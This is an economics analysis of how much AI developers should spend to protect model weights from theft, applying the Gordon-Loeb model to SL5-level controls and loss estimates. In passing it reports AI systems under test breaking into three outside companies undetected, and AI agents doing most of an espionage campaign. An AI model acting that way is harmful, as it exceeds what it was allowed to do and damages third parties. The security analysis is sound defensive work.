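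Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, also reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up. If so, the incident suggests a high v for the business systems and a lower one for the software that Anthropic builds itself. It is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, and an OC4 operation has 100 people and a year. An unnamed Trump administration official reasoned that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. That is a fair inference about the business systems, but nobody has shown that it holds for the weights.

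Since Cathedral was running an authorised test, the intrusion is also no evidence of how often hostile groups try. Tangermann mentions another case that might be. In the same month, police arrested a man accused of bugging an executive conference room at OpenAI. If the accusation is true, someone was attempting espionage against a frontier developer, though not necessarily to get its weights.

### Why a clean record proves little

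There seems to be no publicly known case of a spy or criminal secretly copying the weights of a leading closed model. The leaks that RAND counted in 2024 involved models from Meta and Mistral, and became known because the models appeared online.

A developer with no known thefts may still have lost its weights, because copying them leaves nothing missing. The thief also has good reason to keep quiet, especially if it hopes to steal the next model. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

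Victims can miss much less skilful intrusions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) covers Anthropic's disclosure that AI systems it was testing had hacked into three outside companies undetected. The Deep View's *How Anthropic models made easy prey of 3 enterprises* attributes the breaches to weak passwords and exposed systems, so those companies were probably easier targets than a frontier developer. The size of the weights also makes a theft easier for a developer to notice, but nobody knows how often that is enough for the developer to detect it.

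Even if the developer would have noticed every theft, a short record allows a wide range of risks. Suppose that thefts happen at an average rate of r per year. If the rate is constant and the thefts are independent, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). A common convention is to rule out any rate that would have given such a clean record less than a 5 percent chance. The remaining rates satisfy

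e^(−rn) ≥ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives rn ≤ 3.0, and so r ≤ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A developer with four clean years can therefore rule out only rates above 0.75 thefts a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one theft in any given year is 53 percent. If five developers face the same risk and each has four clean years, their combined 20 developer-years lower the upper limit to 0.15 thefts a year per developer, or a 14 percent chance. Lowering it to 0.01 would take 300 clean developer-years.

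If developers notice only a fraction d of thefts, the limit rises to 3/(nd). When d is one fifth, the 20 developer-years without a known theft count as only four, and the limit goes back to 0.75. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because both the weights and the attackers have been changing quickly.

The true rate could be far below these limits, but a developer could hardly set a budget from the record alone. Suppose a theft would cost $1 billion, a figure invented for illustration. After four clean years, the yearly chance of theft could still be anywhere from zero to 53 percent, so the ceiling on spending, 37 percent of the expected loss, could be anywhere from zero to $194 million.

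An alternative is to use base rates from other businesses. *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics* (Carfora and Orlando, 2024) gives an American business a 91 percent chance of getting through a year without a data breach, and so a 9 percent chance of having at least one. The breach records it uses include lost laptops and accidental disclosures, and only about two thirds of the events were malicious. Carfora and Orlando warn that the records omit breaches that were never publicly acknowledged. The 9 percent also combines t and v, because a business that was never attacked looks the same in the records as one that stopped every attack.

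### When attacks come in bursts

An average rate doesn't show when attacks happen, and they often come in bursts, such as after someone discovers a new software flaw. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) adds these bursts to the Gordon–Loeb model by using a Hawkes process, in which each attack makes another more likely for a while. In the paper's main example, attacks start at a rate of 27 a year. Each one adds 9 to the rate, and half of that increase fades within about 17 days. The firm faces about 60 attacks over the year. Without further spending, 65 percent of them succeed, and each success costs $10,000 on average.

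The firm can change its spending at any moment, and the best policy is to spend more during a burst. Compared with the best constant rate of spending, this policy raises net benefit by 15 percent if the firm starts with very little security and by 2.6 percent if it starts with a lot.

Getting the average number of attacks right matters much more than allowing for bursts. Callegaro and colleagues tested a firm that starts with no added security and plans as if attacks were spread evenly. The policy that allows for bursts does only 0.04 to 0.6 percent better if the firm expects the correct average, but 7.6 to 11.4 percent better if it expects only 27 attacks a year.

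Callegaro and colleagues also found that the best level of spending is substantially higher when attacks cluster more, but their comparison doesn't isolate clustering. They reduced clustering by making each attack's effect fade faster, which by their own formula also cuts the expected number of attacks from about 61 a year to 33. Much of the difference in spending could be due to this drop in attacks.

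The firm in the model loses money in every breach, whereas a state that steals the same weights twice gains almost nothing the second time. If only the first theft matters, bursts can slightly reduce the average annual risk for a given number of attempts. Suppose a developer faces ten attempts in ten years, each with a 5 percent chance of success. If they come one a year, the chance of a theft is 5 percent every year. If all ten come in one year, it is 40 percent in that year and zero in the others, for an average of 4 percent. A burst that exploits a new flaw may have a higher success rate, which would raise the risk again. The firm in the model also sees every attack as it arrives, so it knows when to spend more, but a developer can't count on seeing attacks by a capable state.

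### What another dollar buys

The effect of further spending is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. In class I with β = 1, a researcher could estimate α, the productivity of security, by comparing similar organisations that spend different amounts. If those that spent an extra $100,000 suffered half as many successful attacks from the same number of attempts, α would be 0.00001, the value in the earlier examples. But organisations that spend different amounts are rarely similar. Those that face more attacks tend to buy more security, and better monitoring reveals more breaches, so effective spending can look useless in the data.

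Much of the empirical work comes from Japan. Tanaka, Matsuura and Sudoh (2005), in *Vulnerability and information security investment*, studied municipalities with online services, and their data suggest that decisions about security spending depend on vulnerability. This is evidence about how organisations choose their budgets, not about whether the spending works. Liu, Tanaka and Matsuura (2008), in *Empirical-Analysis Methodology for Information-Security Investment and Its Application to Reliable Survey*, examined how spending affected Japanese firms' exposure to computer viruses and found only weak support for the investment model.

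Carfora and Orlando link the breach function to a measure that managers already use, the return on security investment, which is the reduction in expected loss minus the amount spent, divided by the amount spent. A firm could in principle work backwards from a measured return to α. In the small example from the 2002 paper, spending $41,421 reduces the expected loss by $58,579, a return of 41 percent. A firm that knew its original expected loss was $200,000 and observed that return could calculate that α = 0.00001. But to observe the return, the firm would have to measure losses that never happened. A developer protecting weights would also need to know the original chance of theft, which is what it is trying to estimate.

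The values of α used for ordinary firms give absurd results for weights. Callegaro and colleagues use a value that matches an earlier calibration on synthetic data, in which the first $10,000 of security halves the chance that an attack succeeds. With that α, a developer could cut the chance from 65 percent to 0.6 percent by spending $1 million, although in 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet reach SL5.

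Because α is measured per dollar, it depends on the size of the organisation, what it is protecting and who is attacking. A virus infects any machine it can, while a state that wants a particular model can study one developer for years. Data from municipalities and ordinary firms also cover only the early part of the curve, where protection is cheap. They can't show what happens after a developer has bought all the standard protections and must start isolating its networks or vetting its suppliers.

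### How AI tools change the estimates

Any estimate of these quantities will go out of date quickly. In 2024, RAND marked seven of its 38 routes as ones whose nature could change very rapidly, including social engineering and attacks on machine learning software. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators* reports that AI did roughly 80 to 90 percent of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign, with people stepping in only occasionally. An attacker who needs so little labour can make more attempts, and a less skilled group may be able to run an operation that once required a higher class of attacker. Attackers are also getting faster. According to The Deep View, the security company CrowdStrike reported in 2026 that they now go after 88 percent of known flaws within two days.

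The same tools make some kinds of defence cheaper. Cathedral's agents found weaknesses in less than 12 hours, and a developer could run similar agents against its own suppliers' software. Thiergart mentions that somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system, which is as useful for repairing Linux as for attacking it. But finding a flaw helps the defender only if the repair comes before the attack, and two days is not long for a large company to update all its systems. The 2026 evidence that attacks have become cheaper is clearer than the evidence that defence has.

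The best budget depends on both changes. For the earlier class I firm with a potential loss of $40 million, it was $1.31 million. If AI tools double the threat probability, the best budget rises to $1.90 million. If instead they double what each dollar of defence achieves, it falls to $950,000, because the firm can buy most of the protection it wants for less. If they do both, it is $1.36 million, and a firm that accounted only for the higher threat probability would overspend by more than half a million dollars.

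## Security bought in large steps against many routes of theft

The formulas so far assume a developer can buy security a dollar at a time, with each dollar lowering the risk a little. Protection against ordinary criminals roughly fits this assumption, since a firm can add a monitoring tool or a few more hours of an engineer's time. Protection against a capable state is harder to buy that way because much of it comes in large steps, such as buildings, chips and staff that take years to arrange. A thief who finds one route closed can also try another. Either feature can raise the best level of spending above 37 percent of expected loss.

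### What SL5 would require

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for RAND's highest security level, written by members of a task force that Thiergart co-leads. It concentrates on measures that a developer has to plan years ahead.

Buildings are the clearest case of security bought in large steps. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection, inside "weight enclaves" that contain only the machines that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, built to US government rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence, with unbroken walls, shielding against radio emissions, and no windows unless safety codes require them. A developer can't easily convert an ordinary data centre into such a facility.

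The chips take just as long. They have to run only approved code and keep the weights hidden even from the host computer. Manufacturers must build these features into the silicon, so a developer has to request them while the chip is still being designed. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's processor for part of this protection. They suggest that a developer might address one of the gaps without the manufacturer by running only bundles of operations it has already checked for leaks.

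Money may not be enough to protect the weights from staff. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two of them must always be present. Private companies can't investigate their employees as thoroughly as a government can, and the draft leaves open whether SL5 is possible without government help or even new laws. If SL5 isn't possible without them, the breach function stops falling beyond some level of spending.

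Many of these measures also depend on one another. An attacker who can alter a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, can switch off its memory protection and encryption. A developer that paid for everything except firmware protection might therefore have bought very little security against that attacker. An attacker who tampers with the chip in the factory can bypass every other mechanism.

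Not all of the draft's requirements are all-or-nothing. Wherever two sites connect, it requires at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. An attacker has to defeat both, so the second device multiplies the protection of the first, which is the pattern behind Lelarge's argument for log-convexity. A guarded double door also keeps out a burglar even if the chips are insecure. The package is closest to all-or-nothing against the top state operations that SL5 is meant to stop.

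### One indivisible project

Suppose that a developer can buy only one thing, a project that costs F and lowers the chance of a successful attack from v to s. It should buy the project whenever

F < (v − s)L

The expected loss is vL, so the developer can justify spending up to a share (v − s)/v of it. That share approaches 100 percent as s approaches zero.

Suppose, using invented figures, that v is 0.5, s is 0.05 and L is $100 billion. The expected loss is $50 billion, and the project saves $45 billion of it. If the project costs $30 billion, the developer gains $15 billion by spending 60 percent of its expected loss. A developer that treated 37 percent as a firm limit would spend at most $18.4 billion and miss that gain.

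But this share falls as the loss grows. If L is $1 trillion, the same $30 billion project costs only 6 percent of the expected loss. An indivisible project breaks the bound only when its price is a large part of the loss it prevents. Whether high security breaks the bound therefore depends on its price relative to the expected loss, and estimates of that loss are very uncertain.

Gordon and Loeb concede part of this in a footnote. If new security has a fixed cost F on top of the adjustable spending z, the optimal total spending, as a share of the expected loss vL, rises by F/vL. With an expected loss of $50 billion and a fixed cost of $10 billion, the ceiling rises from 37 to 57 percent. They add that a firm should buy nothing if F is large enough, but they don't work out how high total spending can go before that happens.

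In class II, a firm at the 37 percent ceiling has a net benefit equal to 26 percent of its expected loss, so it would accept a fixed cost of up to that much, for a total of 63 percent. With more productive security, the best variable spending might be 23 percent of the expected loss and leave 10 percent of the risk (class II with rvL = 10). The firm would then accept a fixed cost of up to 67 percent, for a total of 90 percent. The more effective the security is once the firm has paid the fixed cost, the closer the total can come to the whole expected loss.

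### Ten open routes

The bound can also fail when the developer can buy security in amounts as small as it likes, if there are several routes to the same weights. Gordon and Loeb assumed a single threat and wrote that there was "no reason to believe" a more complex model would yield additional insights.

Imagine ten routes, such as bribing an employee, tampering with a chip or breaking in over the network. Each is open with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and a thief who finds any one of them open gets the weights. Each route needs its own spending, because vetting employees doesn't stop a chip from leaking radio signals. Spending $1 million on a route cuts the chance that it is open by 63 percent, and each further million cuts what remains by the same proportion. The routes are identical, so the developer does best by dividing its budget equally. If z is the total in millions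 of dollars, the chance that an attack succeeds is

S = 1 − (1 − 0.5e^(−z/10))^10

On any single route this is exponential decay, which obeys the 37 percent bound. The ten together don't. With a potential loss of $50 million, the results are:

| Total spending | Chance an attack succeeds | Saved by the last $10 million | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 99.9% | | $0 |
| $10 million | 86.9% | $6.5 million | −$3.5 million |
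| $20 million | 50.4% | $18.3 million | $4.8 million |
| $30 million | 22.3% | $14.0 million | $8.8 million |
| $40 million | 8.8% | $6.7 million | $5.6 million |

The best amount is almost exactly $30 million, or 60 percent of the expected loss.

Early spending achieves little because other routes stay open. The first $10 million lowers the chance that any given route is open from 50 to 18 percent, but a thief with ten routes will usually still find one open. The first dollar saves about 5 cents. Closing the remaining routes makes much difference only when most are probably closed already. Each $10 million in the table removes a larger proportion of the remaining risk than the one before (13 percent, then 42, 56 and 61), so the function isn't log-convex at any point.

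The best budget also jumps in the ten-route example. If the potential loss is below about $38 million, the developer should spend nothing. Just above that, it should spend about $26 million, more than two thirds of its expected loss. As with the indivisible project, the share falls again if the loss is much larger. At $1 billion, the best budget is about $62 million, or 6 percent. The secret that Gordon and Loeb thought not worth protecting, a plan to sell part of a business, also had too many possible leaks to monitor. In the ten-route example, however, spending nothing is right only below the $38 million threshold.

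Real weights resemble this example in that a developer has many routes to close against a top state operation, according to RAND's ratings. But where a thief has to complete several routes in turn, they act as successive barriers whose effects multiply. It is also doubtful that the routes are independent, since a company that is careless about one is probably careless about others. If all ten routes were open or closed together, they would count as a single route, though a developer would still have to pay to close each. The example shows that many routes can break the bound, but not that they do for any actual developer.

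### A limit on every route at once

A developer may not have to pay for protection against each route separately. Thiergart and colleagues require hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave. Weights take up terabytes, while a model's answers are usually much smaller. At a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take about 230 days, even for a thief who had escaped detection and defeated every other protection on the network.

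In the ten-route example, suppose a limit of this sort costs $5 million and makes seven of the routes useless. The developer should then spend about $9.5 million on the other three, which brings its total budget to about $14.5 million, or 29 percent of the original expected loss. The chance that an attack succeeds falls to 6 percent. So one measure that works against many routes can bring the best budget back below the ceiling and make the weights much safer.

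The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. The draft's main use case is a developer whose models do AI research inside the company, and the public can't reach any part of its secure network. A popular commercial service is harder to protect this way. If it sent out 10 megabytes of text a second, the limit would have to be high enough to let those two terabytes out in a little over two days.

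A limit on how much data can leave over the network also does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. It even requires some drives to leave, because enclaves that need to exchange more data than the limit allows must send it on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The resulting slower or more expensive training would also be a cost of security, though it would not appear in the security budget.

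### Paying in stages

Gordon and Loeb's defence of the smooth curve is weak here. They argue that firms can split up payments and later reverse some purchases, but the breach function depends on what the money buys, and shielding half a building doesn't give half the protection. Reselling equipment lowers the net price of a large project but doesn't make the project divisible.

A better argument for staging is that it lets the developer wait for information. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the SL5 Task Force's aim as giving American developers the option of activating SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The developer would pay early for the measures that take longest and postpone the others until it knows whether they are needed.

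To see what such an option might be worth, suppose the $30 billion project requires $6 billion now and $24 billion later. There is a 40 percent chance that a theft will cost $100 billion and a 60 percent chance that it will cost only $20 billion. The developer finds out which before it pays for the second stage, and no theft occurs in the meantime. If it commits to the whole project today, it spends $30 billion to save an average of $23.4 billion, so it loses $6.6 billion on average. If it commits only to the first stage, it can spend the other $24 billion if the higher figure proves right, which would save $45 billion, and stop otherwise. That plan gains $2.4 billion on average.

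Staging can therefore justify starting a project that the developer shouldn't yet buy outright. A developer that goes ahead still exceeds the 37 percent bound, because it ends up spending $30 billion against an expected loss of $50 billion. Staging also leaves the weights under the old protection for up to six months after the decision, and a state may need less time than that to steal them.

These delays limit the value of a recent suggestion from the model's inventors. The University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) reports that Gordon, Loeb and their colleague Lei Zhou still recommend a general ceiling of 37 percent in the face of AI-driven attacks. They argue that although the model is static, a firm can keep updating its estimates of the threat, the loss and the effect of spending. That works for security a firm can buy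 within weeks. But a developer that doubles its estimate of the threat in March can't have a new facility by June, so it also needs to forecast the threat several years ahead.

### Fitting the model to tiers

The same three researchers had already adapted the model to security that comes in levels. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2020), in *Integrating cost–benefit analysis into the NIST Cybersecurity Framework via the Gordon–Loeb Model*, used the four tiers that the US standards agency NIST defines for managing cyber risk. Tier 1 is informal and mostly reactive, while a Tier 4 organisation continuously adapts to new threats. If reaching tier i costs z_i in total and leaves a breach probability of S_i, the firm should move up from tier i to the next when

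L ≥ (z_(i+1) − z_i)/(S_i − S_(i+1))

They prove that, under diminishing returns, each tier needs a larger potential loss to justify it than the tier below. A firm can therefore move up one tier at a time and stop at the first one that isn't worthwhile.

In their numerical example the four tiers cost $0.1 million, $1 million, $3 million and $7 million, and the breach function belongs to class I, with β = 1. Gordon and colleagues state that a firm needs an expected loss of $40.5 million to justify Tier 4. That is the point at which a firm free to spend any amount would choose $7 million. If the firm can buy only whole tiers, their own rule gives lower thresholds:

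| Tier | Total cost | Expected loss that justifies it | Cost as a share of that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.1 million | $2.1 million | 5% |
| 2 | $1 million | $3.15 million | 32% |
| 3 | $3 million | $7.5 million | 40% |
| 4 | $7 million | $22.5 million | 31% |

A firm with an expected loss just above $7.5 million should pay for Tier 3, which brings its spending to nearly 40 percent of that loss. If the firm could spend any amount instead of buying in tiers, it would never be justified in spending more than 25 percent under this function. So even in an example designed to fit the model, buying in steps can push spending slightly above the 37 percent limit.

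The example is mild because all four tiers lie on a curve with diminishing returns, and RAND's levels may not. In the invented figures from the earlier test of log-convexity, spending $50 million lowers a state agency's chance of success from 90 to 80 percent, and another $100 million lowers it to 20 percent. The first step is justified only if the potential loss is at least $500 million, but the second needs only $167 million. If the potential loss is $300 million, a developer that considers one step at a time will refuse the first, which saves $30 million for $50 million, and so will never reach the second. Together the two steps cost $150 million, or 56 percent of the expected loss, and save $210 million. With levels like these, the developer has to compare every level with its current position, not only with the level below.

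Gordon and colleagues also note that some customers may deal only with firms at a high tier, and that the extra business can justify a tier that the security benefits alone don't. Kanai and Matsuura include this effect in a stepwise model of Japan's planned ratings, which run from three stars to five. In their model, a rating attracts new customers and deters some attackers, who can look it up in a public register. The firm gets both effects only when it reaches the rating's threshold, so the best level of spending jumps from one threshold to the next.

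In the main simulation, a firm outside the scheme would spend about 15 percent of its expected loss on security. It moves to three stars once about 11 percent of the market has adopted the scheme, to four at 66 percent and to five at 98 percent. The five-star rating costs 42 percent of the firm's original expected loss, but most of the increase pays for access to customers. Going from no rating to five stars costs the firm an extra 66,000 (the paper gives no currency) and saves it about 13,000 in expected losses, while the new business is worth 150,000.

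In Kanai and Matsuura's model, subsidising a minimum level of security can also leave firms stuck at that minimum. When three stars cost less and the advantages of four stay the same, firms join the scheme but never go further, because the next step has become relatively expensive. Kanai and Matsuura call this the "checkbox compliance trap". A government that rewarded AI developers for reaching SL3 could have the same problem if customers didn't care about SL4.

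The cost of upgrading depends on how much of the earlier spending is still useful. Kanai and Matsuura suggest measuring this with a number ρ between 0 and 1. Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one then costs τ₄ − ρτ₃, where τ₃ and τ₄ are the full costs of three and four stars. Their simulations don't include ρ, but it matters a great deal for weights. In the example of the state agency, the two steps together cost $150 million if the developer can reuse everything from the first. If it can reuse nothing, because its first data centre can't be converted, it pays $50 million and then $150 million, a total of $200 million. A developer that expects to need SL5 might therefore do better to skip a level than to reach each one in turn.

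### Security that protects several generations of models

A secure facility can protect next year's AI model as well as this year's. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover a single investment that protects several sets of information with correlated risks. When losses are measured by their expected value, the savings for each AI model can simply be added together, even if one break-in would expose them all. A facility may therefore be worth buying to protect five AI models even if it is too expensive for one.

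*The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) extends the model over time. It treats security as capital, K, a stock of equipment, software and skills that lowers the expected loss year after year. This capital depreciates at a yearly rate δ, and the money tied up in it could earn a return r elsewhere. Holding it therefore costs (r + δ)K a year, roughly what the firm would pay to rent the same protection. The firm should add capital until another dollar of it reduces the yearly expected loss by r + δ dollars, rather than by a full dollar as in the original model.

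With a class I function, the 37 percent limit then applies to this yearly cost. The limit on the capital itself is

K ≤ 0.37/(r + δ) × yearly expected loss

Krutilla and colleagues consider returns of 3 to 20 percent and depreciation of 10 to 33 percent. A firm could justify security capital worth up to 2.84 times its yearly expected loss at the low end of both ranges, and up to 0.70 times at the high end. In their main example, the best level of protection for a firm that treats security as lasting removes between 59 and 84 percent of its expected loss, compared with 37 percent in the original model.

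Suppose every year brings a new model that would be just as costly to lose, so the expected loss of $50 billion recurs annually. With r + δ at 0.13, the $30 billion project costs $3.9 billion a year, or 8 percent of the yearly expected loss. At 0.53 it costs $15.9 billion, or 32 percent. Both are within the 37 percent limit, which the project far exceeded when it protected only one model. A developer that compares a building's full price with one year's expected loss will greatly underestimate how affordable high security is.

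However, the parts of an SL5 system last for very different lengths of time. The building might last for decades. Krutilla and colleagues cite a typical replacement cycle of three to five years for IT equipment in large organisations, and security features built into a chip are lost when the chip is replaced. Staff leave, and those with the highest clearance need a new check every 13 months. A new attack method could also make part of the system worthless overnight, which is the same as a sudden rise in δ.

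The extension also leaves out construction time. The best amount of capital in the model is constant from the start, as if the firm could acquire it immediately. If a developer has to pay for a facility three years before it opens, and could have earned 20 percent a year on the money, the $30 billion is equivalent to about $52 billion by opening day. At the higher depreciation rate, this raises the yearly cost from $15.9 billion to $27.5 billion, or 55 percent of the yearly expected loss. At a 3 percent return, the delay hardly matters, and the yearly cost stays below 9 percent of the expected loss.

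## What a theft costs the developer

The examples so far used invented losses from $400,000 to $1 trillion. AI companies now publish enough about their finances to narrow that range for the part of the loss the developer bears.

For weights, λ is the amount by which a theft lowers the present value of the developer's profits. Let π₁, π₂ and so on be the yearly profits without a theft, π₁′, π₂′ and so on the profits after one, and r the yearly return that investors expect. Then

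λ = (π₁ − π₁′)/(1 + r) + (π₂ − π₂′)/(1 + r)² + …

If the discount rate r is 12 percent, a theft that lowers profit by $1 billion in the first year and $500 million in the second costs the developer $1.29 billion in present value.

The cost of a theft is measured against what would have happened without it. If a customer was already about to leave for a rival, the revenue lost when that customer goes is not part of the cost. The definition also covers a developer that loses money. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at $20.92 billion, on reported revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. A theft that increased the loss to $22 billion would have cost OpenAI about $1.1 billion that year.

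### Training cost, the thief's price and market value

The cost of training a model, which people often use to estimate the loss from a theft, is a poor guide. The thief avoids paying it, but the developer still has the model and doesn't need to train it again. Public figures for training costs are also vague. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic told investors only that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars. Suppose a model cost $2 billion to train. If a rival is about to give away an equally good one, a theft costs the developer almost nothing. But if nobody else will match the model for a year and it earns $10 billion in that time, a theft could cost several billion.

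The price a thief would pay measures the thief's gain, which can be much larger or smaller than the developer's loss. An intelligence agency might pay $100 million for a copy of the weights and use it only to translate intercepted messages, in which case the developer would lose no customers. An activist might pay nothing for the weights and post them online, and anyone with enough chips could then compete with the developer.

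Market value is the most misleading of the three because it is so large. In June 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Rolfes (2026) calculated in *Anthropic*, an analysis for the data company PitchBook, that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify that price. Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market in November worth roughly $1.75 trillion.

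*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. The adjusted operating profit for the quarter was therefore about $1.8 billion, only 0.1 percent of the November valuation. Investors are mostly paying for models that don't exist yet, and a thief who copies today's weights doesn't get those.

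### Lost customers and cheaper imitation

The most direct loss comes from a rival that runs the copy and sells access to it. The size of this loss depends on how much profit the developer made from each customer it loses. Before Anthropic had published its accounts, Rolfes used projected costs to estimate its gross margin for the second quarter of 2026 at about 44 percent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the computing power. At that margin, a developer with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would lose about $370 million of profit per quarter if it lost 5 percent of its business.

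The loss could be larger if the developer can't cut its spending on chips. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which Anthropic has to pay whether or not customers use that power. But he also expects Anthropic to need more computing power, which suggests it could give the freed chips to other customers or its own researchers.

A developer might keep its customers by cutting prices, but that can cost more than letting some of them leave. A 5 percent price cut on $16.8 billion of quarterly revenue loses $840 million a quarter, and the developer saves nothing on serving costs because it still has to serve every customer.

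Developers already face cheap competition without any theft. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese company Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for a model that rivals the best American ones on several tests. That is half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A thief selling a copy of a stolen model would have to take customers who had already turned down offers like this.

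A rival could also use the stolen model to improve its own through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The figure measures how much imitation happens without theft, not how much profit Anthropic lost.

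Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. If so, stolen weights have become more valuable to an imitator, because someone who has the weights can generate as many answers as their chips allow, and Anthropic cannot stop them by closing accounts. Success against distillation therefore raises λ for weight theft and may give a developer reason to spend more on protecting its weights.

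### Contracts, response costs and delay

A theft could also make customers doubt the developer's security and leave, even if they would never buy from the thief. Rolfes estimates that businesses provide 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them pay over $1 million a year. If 100 of those cancelled, Anthropic would lose at least $100 million a year.

No one knows how many customers would cancel after a theft. In the prospectus it published in October 2026, before first selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned about losing contracts, but for reasons other than theft. Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Among them, Anthropic warned that safety incidents, government intervention or damage to its reputation could hurt its business. Companies write such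 lists partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, so the length of the list doesn't show how large the risks are.

The nearest comparison to a theft is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, abandon them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Customers could react in the same ways to a theft. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon had decided not to depend on a single AI provider, which would also make it easier for the Pentagon to drop a developer with poor security.

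After a theft, the developer would have to investigate, rebuild its systems and perhaps stop training until it had finished. Anthropic recently made such a pause, though before any known theft. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that the company put off the first stage of training a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against weight theft. Anthropic did not say whether this changed the release date, but it acknowledged that security interruptions can delay revenue and weaken its competitive position.

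Mowshowitz's figure for revenue growth in the third quarter is 45 percent, or about 13 percent a month. If all of that growth depended on new models, a one-month delay would leave revenue about 12 percent lower for as long as the growth continued. On quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion, that is about $2 billion a quarter, or $860 million of profit at a 44 percent margin. This is a rough upper estimate, and the true cost is probably much smaller, because the developer can go on improving and selling the models it already has.

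Anthropic chose its delay to prevent a theft, so the cost of the delay is part of z. It would be part of λ if a theft had already happened and forced the delay.

Legal costs are harder to estimate. If courts held the developer liable for what criminals did with a stolen model, it would bear some of the harm to others as its own loss. Insurance might not cover much of that loss. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

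### What a fall in the share price measures

Economists often estimate the cost of a breach from share prices. In an event study, they compare the company's return in the few days around the announcement with the return they would have expected given how the market as a whole moved. They then multiply the difference by the company's market value.

In one of these studies, published in 2003, Gordon, Loeb, Katherine Campbell and Lei Zhou found that shares in American companies fell by about 5 percent on average after newspapers reported unauthorised access to confidential data. They found no significant fall for other breaches. The sample was small, and confidential data often belongs to customers, who then have reason to sue or leave, whereas copied weights expose nothing about customers.

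Five percent of $1.75 trillion is $88 billion, more than 40 times Anthropic's third-quarter operating profit. The theft of one model could justify a fall that large only if it changed investors' view of the company's future, for example by convincing them that it couldn't protect its later models either. The fall would then include the expected loss from thefts of those models too. It would also be hard to separate from the effects of other news. Mowshowitz, for example, judged from prediction markets that the slowdown in Anthropic's third-quarter growth had lowered its value by about 4 percent.

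A fall in the share price also can't be added to the other losses, because it is the market's estimate of the same lost profits. A developer that counted both $2 billion of lost sales and a $2 billion fall in its market value would count one loss twice. The exception is when the lower price itself causes a loss, as when a company has to sell new shares cheaply to pay for chips. And if a state steals the weights and nobody finds out, there is no announcement on which to base an event study.

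### How quickly a lead fades

A theft may cost the developer little, because the developer can keep selling its model and the thief needs chips and customers to compete. The loss would also be smaller the sooner others would have had an equally good model anyway.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far models with downloadable weights trail closed ones. For each open model, he found the first publicly available closed model that had reached the same score on a common index and counted the days between the two releases. Several leading open models were roughly two to six months behind: Llama 3.1 405B by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130, Kimi K3 by 95 and Amazon's Ergo by 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

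Other estimates are somewhat longer. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites Mozilla's estimate of four months. Rolfes thinks a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, but doesn't explain how he got that range.

If a thief steals a model after its release, the exclusive period is shorter still, because part of it has already passed. When open models are 93 days behind, a theft 60 days after release leaves 33 days in which the copy is better than any open model.

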